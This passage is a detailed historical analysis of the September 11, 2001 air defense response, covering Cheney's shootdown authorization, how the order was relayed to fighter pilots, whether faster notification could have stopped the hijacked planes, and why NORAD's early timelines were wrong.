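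Bush and Cheney may well have talked about the pilots' instructions at around 10:00, but the evidence does not establish that Bush gave permission to shoot in that conversation. If he did not, Cheney gave an order he lacked the authority to give, and Bush approved it within about ten minutes. Either way, the order came too late to affect United 93.

### Norman Mineta's testimony

The dispute over the earlier call overlaps with a dispute over when Cheney reached the shelter. Norman Mineta, the secretary of transportation, told the commission in 2003 that he arrived at about 9:20 and found Cheney already there. He said a young man came in several times to tell Cheney how far away a plane was, then asked whether the orders still stood, and Cheney said they did. Mineta took the plane to be American 77.

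If Mineta had the time right, Cheney was in the shelter more than half an hour earlier than the commission concluded, and he had given some kind of order before the Pentagon was hit. Some critics of the official account think it was an order not to fire.

The commission put Cheney's arrival in the shelter's conference room shortly before 10:00, perhaps at 9:58, the time in the shelter's log. A Secret Service agent who arrived with Cheney and Rice immediately phoned his headquarters, a call logged at 10:00. Lynne Cheney reached the White House at 9:52 and found her husband still in the tunnel. The Secret Service put his entry into the tunnel at 9:37, based on alarm data that no longer existed by the time the commission asked.

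Cheney disputed the 9:58 arrival time. At the 2004 meeting he said that two logs recorded his arrival at 9:44, and he guessed that he had arrived between 9:40 and 9:45. Commissioner Jamie Gorelick remarked that he seemed to have a detailed timeline that the commission's staff might lack, and the White House counsel offered to supply it. The 9:44 time is still 24 minutes later than the time Mineta gave. Cheney also recalled that he and Mineta had arrived at about the same time.

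In a *9-11* essay, Kara cites 356 photographs of Cheney's day, which the National Archives released in July 2015, as conclusive proof that Cheney was in his office until shortly before American 77 hit the Pentagon. The photographs agree with the Secret Service's timeline, but "conclusive" goes a little far because the photographer used film and the images have no time stamps.

FAA controllers did not find American 77 until 9:32, so nobody could have been telling Cheney its distance in the minutes after 9:20. Repeated reports of an approaching plane, each with a question about orders, closely resemble what happened with United 93 after 10:10.

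It is less clear why Mineta was wrong. Kara thinks he was off by exactly an hour because he looked at a clock set to Central Time. In one photograph the shelter's clocks show Greenwich, Washington and Mountain time. In an update to the essay, Kara reports that the only other clock appears to show "NATO time", so there may have been no Central clock to misread. An error of exactly one hour also fits poorly with Cheney's memory that they arrived together. The explanation is weak, but the case against 9:20 does not depend on it.

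An entry in a log from NORAD's headquarters seems to favor an earlier order. It reads "VP directs that any threat aircraft over DC may be engaged." The entry has no time, but the commission's staff placed it in their chronology between entries for 9:25 and 9:33 and marked it as an anomaly. They were probably right, because Cheney had not left his office by then, and NORAD's regional headquarters was still telling its sectors at 10:26 that the peacetime rules applied. Someone may have written the entry in a gap on the page later in the morning.

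### From the shelter to NEADS

A lieutenant colonel in the White House passed Cheney's permission to the National Military Command Center several times between 10:14 and 10:19 over the air threat conference call. A chronology kept at the Pentagon puts the first relay at 10:12, a difference within the margin of error for times on that call.

NORAD was on the same call, so it had the news within minutes of Cheney's decision. But its regional headquarters in Florida did not change the rules for another quarter of an hour. The typed chat between the Continental Region and its sectors shows the delay:

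- At 10:11 the western sector asked what rules of engagement it was working under.
- At 10:14 the region cleared the western and southeastern sectors to load live missiles.
- At 10:16 the region told them that the rules were "Peacetime ROE still". ROE stands for rules of engagement.
- At 10:24 the western sector asked for help with the rules again.
- At 10:26 the region replied that the rules were still the peacetime ones and that national leaders were working on changes.

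At 10:31, 28 minutes after United 93 crashed, General Arnold had his staff send the sectors a message that the vice president had cleared them "to intercept tracks of interest and shoot them down if they do not respond".

The commission could not establish how the permission traveled inside NORAD. Eberhart could not explain it because he was making the roughly half-hour trip from his office to the operations center in Cheyenne Mountain. He told the commission that the order had already gone down the chain by the time he arrived. Arnold's message came 17 minutes after the first relay at 10:14. At an airliner's usual speed, the plane would have needed only 10 to 15 minutes to cover 80 miles.

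The permission also changed as people repeated it. Each version below is what one person or office understood Cheney to have allowed.

| Time | Passed on by | To | What fighters could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney | Military aide in the shelter | Engage the plane reported 80 miles out |
| 10:12 | Shelter | Pentagon | Take out an aircraft if they could confirm a hijacking |
| 10:16 | Shelter | Pentagon | Engage "any" aircraft heading for Washington "without authorization" |
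| 10:25 | Secret Service | Cheney's protective detail | Shoot down the aircraft if it got too close to the White House |
| 10:31 | Arnold | NORAD's sectors | Shoot down tracks of interest that did not respond |
| 10:42 | Continental Region | NORAD's sectors | Shoot if aircraft did not respond, in order to save lives on the ground |

In the 10:16 entry, "without authorization" might describe planes that had no permission to approach Washington, or it might mean that fighters did not need to ask again before firing. The 10:12 version required a pilot to know that hijackers had taken the plane, but the 10:31 version required only that the plane ignore him, so it would have let him fire on a plane that had not been hijacked but had a broken radio.

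### What NEADS told the pilots

An officer on the operations floor at NEADS read Arnold's message aloud at 10:32, and the controllers answered that the director of operations was "saying no". When the officer asked if there was a conflict over the order, one controller replied, "Right now no, but—". The officer then read the message out again, stressing that the order came from the vice president.

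Colonel Marr, the battle commander, told the commission that he did not pass the order on because he did not know its ramifications. Major Nasypany, the mission crew commander, and James Fox, who supervised the weapons team, said they did not relay it to the pilots over New York and Washington because they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, proceed.

Their hesitation is understandable. The message was a typed line in a chat window with an instruction to shoot at aircraft that did not respond. It did not specify how many warnings to give, who would make the final decision, or what to do over a crowded city. At 10:38 the region sent nearly the same message again, and the explanation that followed at 10:42 did not cover these points either.

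Twenty minutes earlier, shortly after 10:10, Nasypany had told the Langley pilots over Washington that they had "negative clearance to shoot", meaning they did not have permission to fire. He did not yet know that United 93 had been heading for the capital or that it had crashed.

The fighter pilots were told to "ID type and tail", meaning to get close enough to identify the type of aircraft and read the registration number on its tail. The commission describes this as the only order the pilots received, while leaders in Washington believed they had ordered them to "take out" hostile planes. But the recording it cites dates from 10:10 and 10:11, before the shootdown message existed. In those minutes, the pilots were told to look and not to shoot. The evidence that their instructions did not change after 10:31 is that Nasypany and Fox said they did not pass the message on.

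According to Kara's essay on the conference call, NEADS was so insistent in these instructions because its staff were trying to intercept an unknown aircraft over the White House and were not thinking of United 93. The aircraft turned out to be one of the Langley fighters. A pilot with permission to destroy anything unidentified over Washington might have attacked his wingman.

Pilots and controllers kept asking Fox what they could do. According to the labels on recordings from the NEADS floor, the answer at 10:51 was that the country was "currently at peace", and at 10:53 that new direction was on its way. At 11:02 a controller asked for direction to kill, and the 11:03 recording is labeled "Cleared to engage". So someone at NEADS did get clearance to use force, an hour after the last crash. The clearance may have been for one suspicious aircraft, not a general one for every fighter, since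 staff there had been discussing a particular track ten minutes earlier.

The commission wrote that the pilots from Langley "never received any type of engagement order". This is fair up to about 10:45, the point at which the commission compares them with the pilots from Andrews, but less certain for the rest of the morning.

### The helicopter

While Arnold's staff were typing the 10:31 message, people in the White House shelter were receiving reports of another hijacked plane, only 5 to 10 miles away. Cheney, believing they had a minute or two, again gave permission to "engage" or "take out" the aircraft. At 10:33 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the air threat conference that he needed to get word to General Myers about an aircraft flying low, 5 miles out. He said the vice president's guidance was to "take them out".

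Then nobody could say where the aircraft had gone. "It drops below the radar screen", Libby said later, "and it's just continually hovering in your imagination". People in the shelter eventually learned that the supposed hijacked plane was a medical evacuation helicopter.

Cheney decided about the helicopter even faster than he had about United 93, and with less information. The Secret Service had passed on an outdated position for United 93, but that plane had been hijacked, while the helicopter had not. According to the Pentagon chronology in the 9/11 Commission's staff paper, Hadley did add that any information about the aircraft would be useful before a fighter shot it down, so he was aware of the danger of a mistake.

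Under the rule NEADS had given its pilots, a fighter pilot would have had to fly close to the helicopter and look at it, and would have seen at once that it was not an airliner. Under Arnold's rule, the outcome is harder to predict because it depends on whether the helicopter's crew happened to be listening to the right frequency. The case was not unusual, since helicopters made up much of what the Otis pilots had to check over New York that morning.

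Cheney told the commissioners that there were about five false reports of hijacked planes during the day after the attacks. One concerned a Korean Airlines jet that was transmitting a hijacking code. He said people resolved every case without firing.

### The fighters from Andrews

The 113th Wing of the District of Columbia Air National Guard flew F-16s from Andrews, about ten miles from the White House. It was not part of NORAD and had no alert role. The orders its commander, General David Wherley, received did not come through the Pentagon.

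The request started with the Secret Service, which wanted fighters over the White House. Senior agents from the president's detail had an open line to FAA headquarters, and staff there called the control tower at Andrews, which told the wing. FAA headquarters never asked the Pentagon for fighters that morning, yet its staff helped the Secret Service find some.

Wherley called the Secret Service after hearing secondhand that it wanted planes in the air. The agent he reached was also on the phone with a colleague at the White House, and relayed instructions that the colleague said came from the vice president. Wherley was to send up fighters, protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol.

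Wherley had to translate this guidance into an instruction for pilots, and he chose "weapons free", a standard military rule of engagement that leaves the decision to shoot to the cockpit, in this case to the lead pilot. An aircraft had to threaten the Capitol before anyone fired on it, but the guidance set no procedure for deciding when one did. The lead pilot could make that judgment without approval from the ground.

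The first fighter from Andrews took off at 10:38. According to Kara, the wing sent Major Billy Hutchison back up, although he was short of fuel, because of a false report of an aircraft 5 miles out. Wherley gave the weapons-free instruction to the pilots who took off at 10:42 and afterward. By 10:45, two sets of fighters were over Washington. The Langley pilots were allowed to identify aircraft but not to fire, while the Andrews pilots could fire at their own discretion.

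The first of these pilots, Lieutenant Colonel Marc Sasseville and Lieutenant Heather Penney, took off at 10:42, after the plane they were ordered to stop had already crashed. They have since said in interviews that there was no time to arm their F-16s, which carried no missiles and only practice ammunition for the gun. They accepted the order expecting that they would have to ram an airliner to bring it down, which would probably have killed them.

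Nobody in the normal chain of command seems to have known about the Andrews fighters. The commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or officers at the Pentagon's command center knew during the morning that the fighters were in the air or had different rules. When Thomas Kean, the commission's chair, raised it at the 2004 meeting, Bush was surprised, asked him to repeat "ordered by the Secret Service?" and said he had not known.

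It is less clear what Cheney knew about the launch. According to the commission's final report, he and Bush both said they had been unaware of it. Zelikow's memorandum records Cheney answering only that a lot was going on, including in the Situation Room. The agent at the White House said he was passing on Cheney's instructions. That could still be true if the agent was repeating the general order to engage incoming planes and Cheney did not know who would receive it. The Secret Service's timeline supports that reading, since its 10:25 entry says Cheney's protective detail learned that he had directed the military to shoot.

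The order reached pilots faster through the improvised Secret Service route than through the official NORAD one. The Secret Service had the order by 10:25, and pilots were taking off with some version of it 17 minutes later. NORAD had heard the order by about 10:14, but its pilots over Washington still did not have it at 10:45. The Secret Service was faster because it bypassed the people who would have asked what the order meant and those who knew that other fighters were already over Washington. An Andrews pilot looking for a threat to the Capitol could easily have come across a Langley F-16 that he did not expect.

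### "A couple of aircraft"

Bush's orders were supposed to pass through Rumsfeld to Eberhart, but Rumsfeld had no part in the shootdown order until after it had gone out. He and Bush apparently first spoke that morning in a brief call shortly after 10:00. According to a June 2004 staff statement by the 9/11 Commission, they did not discuss hijacked airliners, and no one could recall anything from the call beyond a general request to alert forces.

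At 10:39 Cheney tried to update Rumsfeld on the air threat conference. He said there had been at least three reports of aircraft approaching Washington and that, "pursuant to the President's instructions", he had authorized fighters to take them out. Rumsfeld asked who had received the direction, and Cheney said it had gone through the operations center at the White House. Rumsfeld then asked whether it had reached the aircraft. Cheney said it had, "and it's my understanding they've already taken a couple of aircraft out".

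Rumsfeld replied that he could not confirm that. He had heard that one aircraft was down, but no pilot had reported shooting it.

Cheney was wrong on both points. NEADS had not given its pilots the order, and no fighter had fired at anything. His belief that fighters had shot down a plane came from the news that one was down in Pennsylvania. At 10:18 someone in the shelter had asked the Pentagon whether fighters were responsible, and NORAD had no information. Cheney told the commissioners that he thought "we'd shot it down" and that it took a while to sort out. Bush seems to have had a similar impression. He remembered Cheney telling him that the fighters had "locked on" to a plane and were carrying out his order.

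Nobody on the call could correct them, since the FAA's representative knew almost nothing and NORAD had never located United 93. Rumsfeld was right to ask whether the pilots had the order, but Cheney, the only person who tried to answer, was in a shelter under the White House and had no contact with the pilots.

Rumsfeld told the commission that his main worry was whether the pilots clearly understood their rules of engagement. At 10:46 the Pentagon declared DEFCON 3, which under NORAD's rules gave its commanders emergency authority to order an engagement if they judged that an attack was under way. At 11:15 Rumsfeld told Bush that the Defense Department was refining the rules so pilots would better understand when they could shoot. The department did not send out written rules until after 1:00 p.m., and Andrews received them by fax at 1:45.

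About two minutes after Bush reached an air base in Nebraska that afternoon, officers there also asked him for permission to shoot down a suspicious flight from Madrid. He told them to follow their rules of engagement. A few minutes later they reported that the plane had landed in Madrid.

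## Would faster notification have stopped any of the aircraft?

Faster notification probably would not have stopped American 11, United 175 or American 77. The answer is less clear for United 93. If FAA headquarters had called the military at 9:34, when it learned of the hijacking, the air defenders would have had an estimated 39 to 49 minutes before the plane could reach Washington. Armed fighters arrived over the city well within that time, but they would still have needed an order to shoot down the plane, killing everyone on board.

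To stop an airliner, a fighter pilot had to reach it, pick it out from other traffic and have permission to fire. Earlier notification would have helped with reaching and finding the plane, but much less with getting permission, which had to come from national leaders.

The table estimates how much warning an immediate call would have given NEADS, and the average speed the alert fighters would have needed to reach New York or the Pentagon before the crash. The speeds are distance divided by time, with no allowance for climbing, turning or searching for the plane, so the fighters would have needed to fly faster than shown.

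| Flight | Time of the imagined call | Estimated warning | Estimated speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25, when Boston Center recognized the hijacking | 22 minutes | 625 to 1,400 mph |
| United 175 | 8:55, when a New York Center manager heard of it | 8 minutes | 900 mph |
| American 77 | 9:24, when FAA headquarters learned it was missing | 13 to 14 minutes | 1,000 mph |
| United 93 | 9:34, when FAA headquarters learned of the hijacking | 39 to 49 minutes | None, since fighters were over Washington by about 10:00 |

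### American 11

Boston Center took 13 minutes to reach NEADS, out of the 22 minutes between the controller's discovery of the hijacking and the crash. The Otis fighters took off 15 minutes after NEADS answered. If Boston had reached NEADS at 8:25 and the fighters had still needed 15 minutes, they would have taken off at about 8:40. They would then have needed to average roughly 1,400 mph to cover the 153 miles to New York before the crash.

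NEADS could have saved some of those 15 minutes by ordering the launch immediately. The fighters took seven minutes to get airborne after the launch order, even with the pilots already in their cockpits. With an immediate order and the same seven minutes, they would have had to average about 625 mph, which an F-15 can do, to arrive at about the moment the plane hit the tower.

Fighters that arrived a little sooner would probably only have watched the plane. According to Jones, most of the Boston staff who knew about the hijacking thought the plane might land at Kennedy or Albany, or head for Cuba or elsewhere in the Caribbean. At 8:41, American Airlines' operations center heard that controllers thought it was descending toward Kennedy. A hijacked plane descending toward New York looked much like one about to land, and under the written procedure, the escort was supposed to stay five miles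 behind it.

An earlier call would also have given Boston's controllers a way to get the altitude of a plane whose transponder was off. They could not measure it themselves, and Jones found that most of Boston's staff did not know that NEADS operators could.

### United 175

The Otis fighters took off ten minutes before United 175 hit the South Tower. They would have had to average an estimated 900 mph from takeoff to reach New York by then. An F-15 can exceed that speed at high altitude, but these pilots had no target and no permission to fire. United 175 also approached the city from the southwest, on the far side from Cape Cod, so the fighters would have had to fly even farther to intercept it before it reached Manhattan.

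A call from New York Center at 8:55 would have given NEADS about eight minutes' warning before United 175 hit the South Tower. NEADS would then have had a reason to send the fighters straight to New York City instead of holding them off Long Island, but they would still have been very unlikely to arrive in time.

An earlier warning about American 11 would have helped more against United 175 than a prompt warning about United 175 itself. If the Otis fighters had taken off at about 8:40, they could have averaged roughly 400 mph and reached New York by 9:03. NEADS would also have had a reason to send them there, since American 11 was still flying. Even in this best case for New York, faster notification would only have put the fighters near the city.

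Fighter pilots who arrived in time would still have needed a reason to shoot. General Arnold told the 9/11 Commission in June 2004 that even after his staff saw the hole in the North Tower on television, they did not know a hijacked plane had caused it. A pilot who found United 175 in its last minutes would have had to fire over one of the most crowded places in the country, guessing that a second hijacked plane was about to hit a building.

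More alert bases would not have gotten fighters there in time on the notice NEADS received. General Eberhart, NORAD's commander, testified that Atlantic City was the only Cold War alert site near the attacks that had since closed, and that fighters from there would not have arrived in time either. He was assuming the actual warning times, so his testimony does not address what those fighters could have done with prompt notification.

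### American 77

Fighters would not have taken off any sooner if FAA headquarters had called the Pentagon or NEADS as soon as it learned that American 77 was missing. NEADS ordered the Langley launch at 9:24 anyway, because of a false report about American 11.

The Langley F-16s took off at 9:30. To cover the roughly 130 miles to the Pentagon before 9:37:46, they would have had to average about 1,000 mph. Their wrong turn over the ocean made things worse, but even if they had flown straight toward Washington at 600 mph, they would have been an estimated 50 miles short when the plane hit.

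Fighters could have reached Washington before American 77 only if the call had come much earlier. According to Eberhart, alert crews had to be able to take off within 15 minutes, so a request at 9:05 could have put them in the air by 9:20. They could then have arrived before American 77 by averaging about 440 mph. At 9:05, though, Indianapolis Center still thought the plane had crashed. The FAA would have had to tell the Center about the other hijackings before anyone there could have warned the military.

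NEADS would also have needed the plane's position, which the FAA could not give until Dulles controllers found it at 9:32. Even if fighters had already been over Washington, they would have had less than six minutes to find the plane.

Fighter pilots might have found American 77, since the pilot of an unarmed cargo plane did, but deciding to fire would have been harder. The airliner began its wide turn at 9:34, about five miles from the Pentagon, and dived only after finishing it, so a fighter pilot would have had less than four minutes to recognize an attack and get permission to stop it.

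### United 93

The 9/11 Commission estimated that if United 93 had not crashed at 10:03, it could not have reached Washington before 10:13 and would probably have arrived before 10:23. The 10:13 figure is very cautious, because the plane went down 125 miles from the city and would have had to fly at about 760 mph to arrive by then, which a Boeing 757 cannot do. At 530 mph, the speed at which American 77 hit the Pentagon, it would have arrived at about 10:17. At one point the FAA projected that it would arrive at 10:15.

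NEADS learned of United 93's hijacking at 10:07, after the plane had crashed. If it had kept flying, it would have reached Washington an estimated 6 to 16 minutes after that call. In that time, NORAD would have had to find the plane, get permission to shoot it down and pass the order to the pilots, who would then have had to check that the order was genuine, intercept the plane and fire.

Permission to shoot down aircraft reached NEADS at 10:31, an estimated 8 to 18 minutes after United 93 would have reached Washington. With the notice NEADS actually had, the plane would probably have hit its target unless a commander had ordered the shootdown on his own authority.

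If FAA headquarters had called at 9:34, the estimated time left would have risen to between 39 and 49 minutes, and some of the obstacles would have been much smaller.

With faster notification, NEADS could have started tracking United 93 the way it tracked Delta 1989, because United 93's transponder stayed on until 9:41. Cleveland Center could then have kept giving NEADS the plane's position. Eberhart told the 9/11 Commission that the FAA had not known where the plane was, but Commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste replied that the FAA had lost it only briefly, around Pittsburgh. The timeline in *FAA Awareness*, the staff monograph's chapter on the flight, supports Ben-Veniste. Herndon reported the loss at 9:56 and soon had a new position from another aircraft.

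The Langley pilots did not know that hijacked airliners were the threat. Their lead pilot told the commission that he had "reverted to the Russian threat" and, when he saw the Pentagon burning, thought a cruise missile had come in from the sea. One radio message could have corrected this. But NEADS had launched the pilots because of a reported hijacking without telling them about it, so a call from the FAA would not have guaranteed that they would have been told.

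Getting permission to shoot down an airliner would have remained the largest obstacle, because the people who could give it were hard to reach. Bush was in his motorcade until at least 9:42, Rumsfeld was soon outside helping with the rescue, and Cheney was waiting in the tunnel to be connected to the president.

Bush and Cheney spoke at about 9:45. Cheney's shootdown authorization later took 16 to 21 minutes to reach NEADS. If someone had asked them about United 93 at 9:45 and they had immediately authorized a shootdown, the same delay would have brought the authorization to NEADS between about 10:01 and 10:06, an estimated 7 to 22 minutes before the plane would have reached Washington. If they had decided during their 9:55 conversation instead, it would have arrived between about 10:11 and 10:16. That could have been anywhere from 12 minutes before the plane would have reached Washington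 to 3 minutes after.

These figures are rough and could be too pessimistic. A request about one identified plane with a known position might have moved faster than a general permission that officers found confusing. However, the response to the 1993 Lufthansa hijacking was slow, though that case was much less urgent. The White House at first opposed involving NEADS, and Marr recalled that it took more than six hours to get fighters behind the plane.

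With an immediate call, fighters could probably have intercepted United 93. Whether they would have fired depends mostly on how quickly leaders could have decided and how willing officers would have been to carry out the decision.

### Was NORAD right that it would have stopped United 93?

NORAD officials consistently maintained that if the passengers had not brought United 93 down, the military would have kept it from reaching Washington. They relied on an account in which NEADS learned of the hijacking at 9:16 and launched the Langley fighters in response, but both claims were false. The 9/11 Commission wrote of NORAD's conclusion, "We are not so sure," though the notice NEADS actually received justifies stronger doubt.

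At the June 2004 hearing, Commissioner James Thompson asked Eberhart whether pilots could physically have shot down the other three planes if everything had gone perfectly, including the delivery of Cheney's authorization. Eberhart said NORAD's modeling showed that it could shoot down all four planes under the arrangements in place by 2004.

Minutes later, Eberhart told another commissioner that even the larger Cold War force could not have responded in time. Thompson thought these answers conflicted and asked again, specifying the 2001 forces. Eberhart explained that his answers assumed different amounts of notice. If the FAA had told NORAD "as soon as they knew", he said, "yes, we could shoot down the airplanes."

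The details he gave do not support that answer for 2001. He said NORAD would now have at least 17 minutes' notice of American 11, and its fighters would be in position to fire for eight of those minutes. They would therefore have to be in position about nine minutes after the call. The Otis fighters needed seven minutes to take off after their launch order, which would leave an estimated two minutes to fly from Cape Cod to the plane. The model apparently assumed fighters that were closer or already in the air, so it is weak evidence of what two jets at Otis could have done.

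Eberhart also said that it was important to "see a hostile act" before firing. He explained that a hijacked plane flying level might be part of an ordinary hijacking, or that its passengers might retake control, as those on United 93 tried to do. The rule is sensible, but waiting for a hostile act would have used up much of the time that faster notice would have saved.

The commission was unsure that United 93 would have been shot down, partly because it doubted anyone would have given the order. It thought NORAD's commanders might have ordered a shootdown without Cheney's authorization, but considered this unlikely because the decision was so grave and NORAD was so wary of a mistake. Arnold testified that he would have used emergency authority, adding "God help me if I ever had to do this", but also that he fully expected presidential approval by then. Eberhart said commanders were just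 as concerned about shooting down the wrong plane as about stopping a hijacked one, which supports the commission's view.

Arnold made a better point about the order NEADS held back when he said that pilots trained to receive permission to fire only when they needed it. Controllers would first send them to intercept a particular plane and try to divert it, then tell them they were cleared to fire. The Langley pilots had no particular plane to intercept, so withholding the general order did not by itself mean that NEADS would have refused to let them fire on a specific plane. Marr, however, gave a different reason for holding back the general order.

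NORAD's claim is plausible if the FAA had called at 9:34, but it depends on what people would have been willing to do, which radar data and tapes cannot settle. An earlier call might not have changed how the flight ended. The passengers began their assault at 9:57, and when the plane crashed six minutes later, the Langley fighters had only just reached Washington, 125 miles from the crash site.

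## Why did the first official accounts get the times wrong?

NORAD's claim that it would have stopped United 93 rested on a false account of the morning. For more than two years, officials gave versions of that account to the public, the Senate and the 9/11 Commission. They made four main claims, all of them wrong:

- The FAA told NEADS at 9:16 that hijackers had taken United 93.
- The FAA told NEADS at 9:24 that hijackers had taken American 77.
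- NEADS launched the Langley fighters because of one or both of those warnings.
- The military was following United 93 and was ready to shoot it down if it approached Washington.

The two false times probably came from careless reading of a handwritten log. That explains the third claim less well, because some of the officers who repeated it had taken part in the launch.

### The timeline of September 18, 2001

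NORAD published a one-page timeline a week after the attacks. The table compares that timeline with NORAD's May 2003 testimony and with the times that the tapes support.

| Flight | NORAD's timeline, September 2001 | NORAD's testimony, May 2003 | NEADS first heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:40 | 8:40 | 8:37:52 |
| United 175 | 8:43 | None given | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 9:24 | 9:24 | 9:34, as missing |
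| United 93 | "N/A" | 9:16 | 10:07 |

NORAD's public affairs office began collecting information on September 13, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Forensic Capabilities and Incident Reporting Related to Air Defense Actions* (2005). Staff at NEADS and in Florida supplied it from handwritten logs, radar data, rough transcripts and memory. The investigators could not find out who had put the timeline together, because nobody had kept files on the work. Compiling the timeline was an extra duty for people already working long shifts, and NEADS had moved its historian from collecting records to working with the radars.

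The 9:24 time for American 77 came from a misread entry in a log kept on the NEADS operations floor. The entry reads "American Airlines #N334AA hijacked", and the next one, a minute later, records the hijacked American flight as heading for Washington. N334AA was the tail number of American 11. NEADS had written it down while receiving the false report that American 11 was still in the air. But anyone reading the log a week later knew that American 77 had hit the Pentagon at 9:37, so it was natural to assume that the entries referred to that plane.

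NEADS nearly caught the mistake, according to an email exchange Kara describes in his *9-11* essays. Late on September 16, Brigadier General Doug Moore, who was helping Arnold's staff in Florida, asked NEADS which FAA facility had called at 9:24 about American 77. Colonel Clark Speicher, the deputy commander at NEADS, found the correct log entry, which recorded that the plane was missing, but he gave its time as 9:42 instead of 9:34. He added that his staff had spent six hours trying to get information from the voice tapes and that a full transcript would take days. The timeline NORAD published on September 18 still used the 9:24 time.

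A draft dated September 16 gave the 9:16 time for United 93. NORAD's public affairs director deleted the time, and later told the commission's staff that he had "lost confidence" in it but could not remember why. NORAD replaced it with "N/A" and a note that the FAA and NEADS had been discussing the flight on an open line. No such line was in use at the time. The commission's staff found that people first discussed setting one up at about 9:50.

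In the email, Moore also asked about a 10:08 call concerning United 93. So two days before the timeline came out, at least some NORAD officers knew roughly when the FAA had called, and they could have seen that the call came after the crash.

The 8:43 time for United 175 would have given NEADS 20 minutes' warning. Kara found no document that explained it. The hijackers took the plane at about that time, but nobody on the ground knew it yet. Kara suspects that NORAD misunderstood something the FAA had told it.

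### The FAA's version

The FAA and NORAD argued about the times and never agreed on them. Darlene Freeman, who was preparing the FAA administrator's briefing book, was surprised that NORAD published the timeline so quickly without going over it thoroughly with the FAA. Jeff Griffith said that getting information out of the FAA's own Centers had been "like pulling teeth".

The FAA then made the same mistake about American 77. Todd Zinser, the Department of Transportation's acting inspector general, traced it in a 2006 memorandum to the department's leaders, *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*. He reported that an FAA executive took the 9:24 time from the NEADS log for an internal chronology dated September 18 and did not check the tail number. The FAA's public affairs staff later relied on such documents for the agency's website, where the error stayed until Zinser's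 investigators pointed it out in the fall of 2004.

Zinser found no evidence that the agencies had coordinated their chronologies directly, but Moore wrote that he had given the FAA what NEADS sent him, which the FAA used to brief the White House on September 17. The FAA may therefore have picked up the mistake from NORAD, so the two matching times should not count as independent confirmation.

### How the story grew

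On September 15, 2001, General Weaver of the Air National Guard told reporters that no fighters had gone after United 93, adding, "We weren't even close." The same day, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz said on television that the Defense Department had been following the plane and was prepared to shoot it down. Weaver was right, but Wolfowitz's version persisted.

In October, General Eberhart told the Senate Armed Services Committee that NORAD had received its first notice about American 77 at 9:24. Kara thinks this settled the matter inside NORAD, because the commander had now approved the time. In later written answers, Eberhart said that at 9:33 NORAD had reported another aircraft heading to Washington. NORAD had reported such an aircraft, but it was American 11. A chat log at his headquarters has a 9:24 entry that the original hijacked plane was heading for Washington and that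 Langley's fighters were launching.

In Filson's *Air War Over America*, the official history published by the Air Force command responsible for continental air defense, Marr said that as United 93 flew west, "we received the clearance to kill if need be." Arnold described watching United 93's track wander around Ohio and Pennsylvania before it turned toward Washington, but NEADS had actually tracked Delta 1989.

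The two officers probably did not make this up. United 93 had been in the same area as Delta 1989, so the two planes were easy to confuse afterward. Permission to shoot did not reach NEADS until 10:31, but the officers could also have misremembered it as coming earlier.

### The testimony of May 2003

Jane Garvey, the former FAA administrator, testified to the commission on May 22, 2003. She said at one point that the FAA had first notified NORAD about American 77 at 9:34, which was correct. When a commissioner pointed out that Eberhart had said 9:24, she was unsure and promised an answer that evening. The FAA's written answer gave the incorrect time, 9:24.

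The next day, Colonel Alan Scott, a retired officer from the Continental Region, presented NORAD's timeline. He repeated 9:24 as the notification time for American 77 and gave 9:16 for United 93, a time NORAD had dropped in 2001. But hijackers did not attack United 93's crew until 9:28. The 9:16 log entry recorded the tail number of United 175, and a NEADS tape confirms that staff were discussing that plane.

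Kara thinks the discarded time came back because NORAD's staff reread the log without looking for United 175 and took the first entry about a United plane to mean United 93. The commission's staff pointed to a possible motive. NORAD had to explain why the Langley fighters had flown out over the ocean, and that was easier if they had launched against a plane that was still flying west.

The staff relied on an email that Marr wrote to Scott after the hearing. Marr said that his records showed the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and that he had launched the Langley fighters in case it turned back toward Washington. He wrote that it was easiest to describe the launch as a response to American 77 because "it takes a lot of time to explain to the public" why fighters would go after a plane flying away from the target.

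This email is damaging to Marr because it shows he was willing to let the public have a version he did not believe because it was simpler. But the version he did believe was also false, so it seems more likely that he had lost track of what happened than that he was hiding a truth he remembered.

Scott's slide also blurred the fighters' indirect routes, which the commission had asked NORAD to explain. He later blamed the limits of PowerPoint. Kara drew the routes in PowerPoint himself and found the work tedious but well within any staff officer's ability. Cheri Gott, a NORAD analyst, had already plotted the routes from radar data and briefed the Florida headquarters ten days before the hearing.

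### What the tapes showed

After the hearing, John Farmer wrote to the commission's leaders that perhaps no other part of the public record on the attacks was "so flatly at odds with the truth". His team needed recordings to show what had happened.

NEADS had recorded its operations floor but hardly used the tapes. A technician began transcribing them soon after the attacks but stopped, leaving a partial transcript, when one tape was apparently overwritten or erased. Marr then locked the tapes away to protect them, and nobody above him ordered him to release them to the people preparing the testimony.

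The commission's staff asked for the tapes before visiting NEADS, but some arrived only during the visit. While interviewing people there, the staff found that the transcript did not match the recordings. The commission then subpoenaed NORAD's records.

On a tape from about 9:21, Nasypany incorrectly tells the battle cab that American 11 is still in the air and heading for Washington. "I think we need to scramble Langley right now," he says. The same false report appears in recordings from FAA Centers and in chat logs from NEADS, its headquarters in Florida and Colorado, and the Pentagon. Officers who had worked on the response readily confirmed in interviews that the report had circulated.

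Kara recalls that the staff had to explain the sequence to NORAD one level at a time. Arnold responded, "that is a better story than the one we told." In March 2004 NORAD's commander wrote to the commission to accept its account.

The false account concealed the mistaken report about American 11 and made the warning system appear to have worked. According to NORAD's timeline, the FAA gave 14 minutes' notice of American 77 and 47 minutes' notice of United 93, so there was little reason to ask why FAA headquarters had not called. Those times also made the military look worse, because people reasonably wondered why fighters with that much notice had not caught either plane.

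The public first read long excerpts from the tapes in Vanity Fair in August 2006. The Mail & Guardian's *9/11 tapes expose flaws in military chiefs’ testimony* (2006) raised the possibility that commanders had deliberately misled the commission. Air Force Magazine pointed out that it had described the miscommunication between the FAA and NORAD almost two years earlier.

### Did officials lie?

Some 9/11 commissioners and staff believed that emails and other evidence gave probable cause to suspect that officials had made false statements to hide a "bungled response", the Washington Post reported in August 2006, in a story that Scoop excerpted. According to POGO's *NORAD, Lies and Audiotape*, a summary by a government watchdog group, the commissioners debated the matter at a secret meeting after their hearings ended. They considered going to the Justice Department but instead referred it to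 the inspectors general of the Defense and Transportation departments in July 2004, less than a month before the commission closed. The commission had not itself investigated whether anyone knowingly lied.

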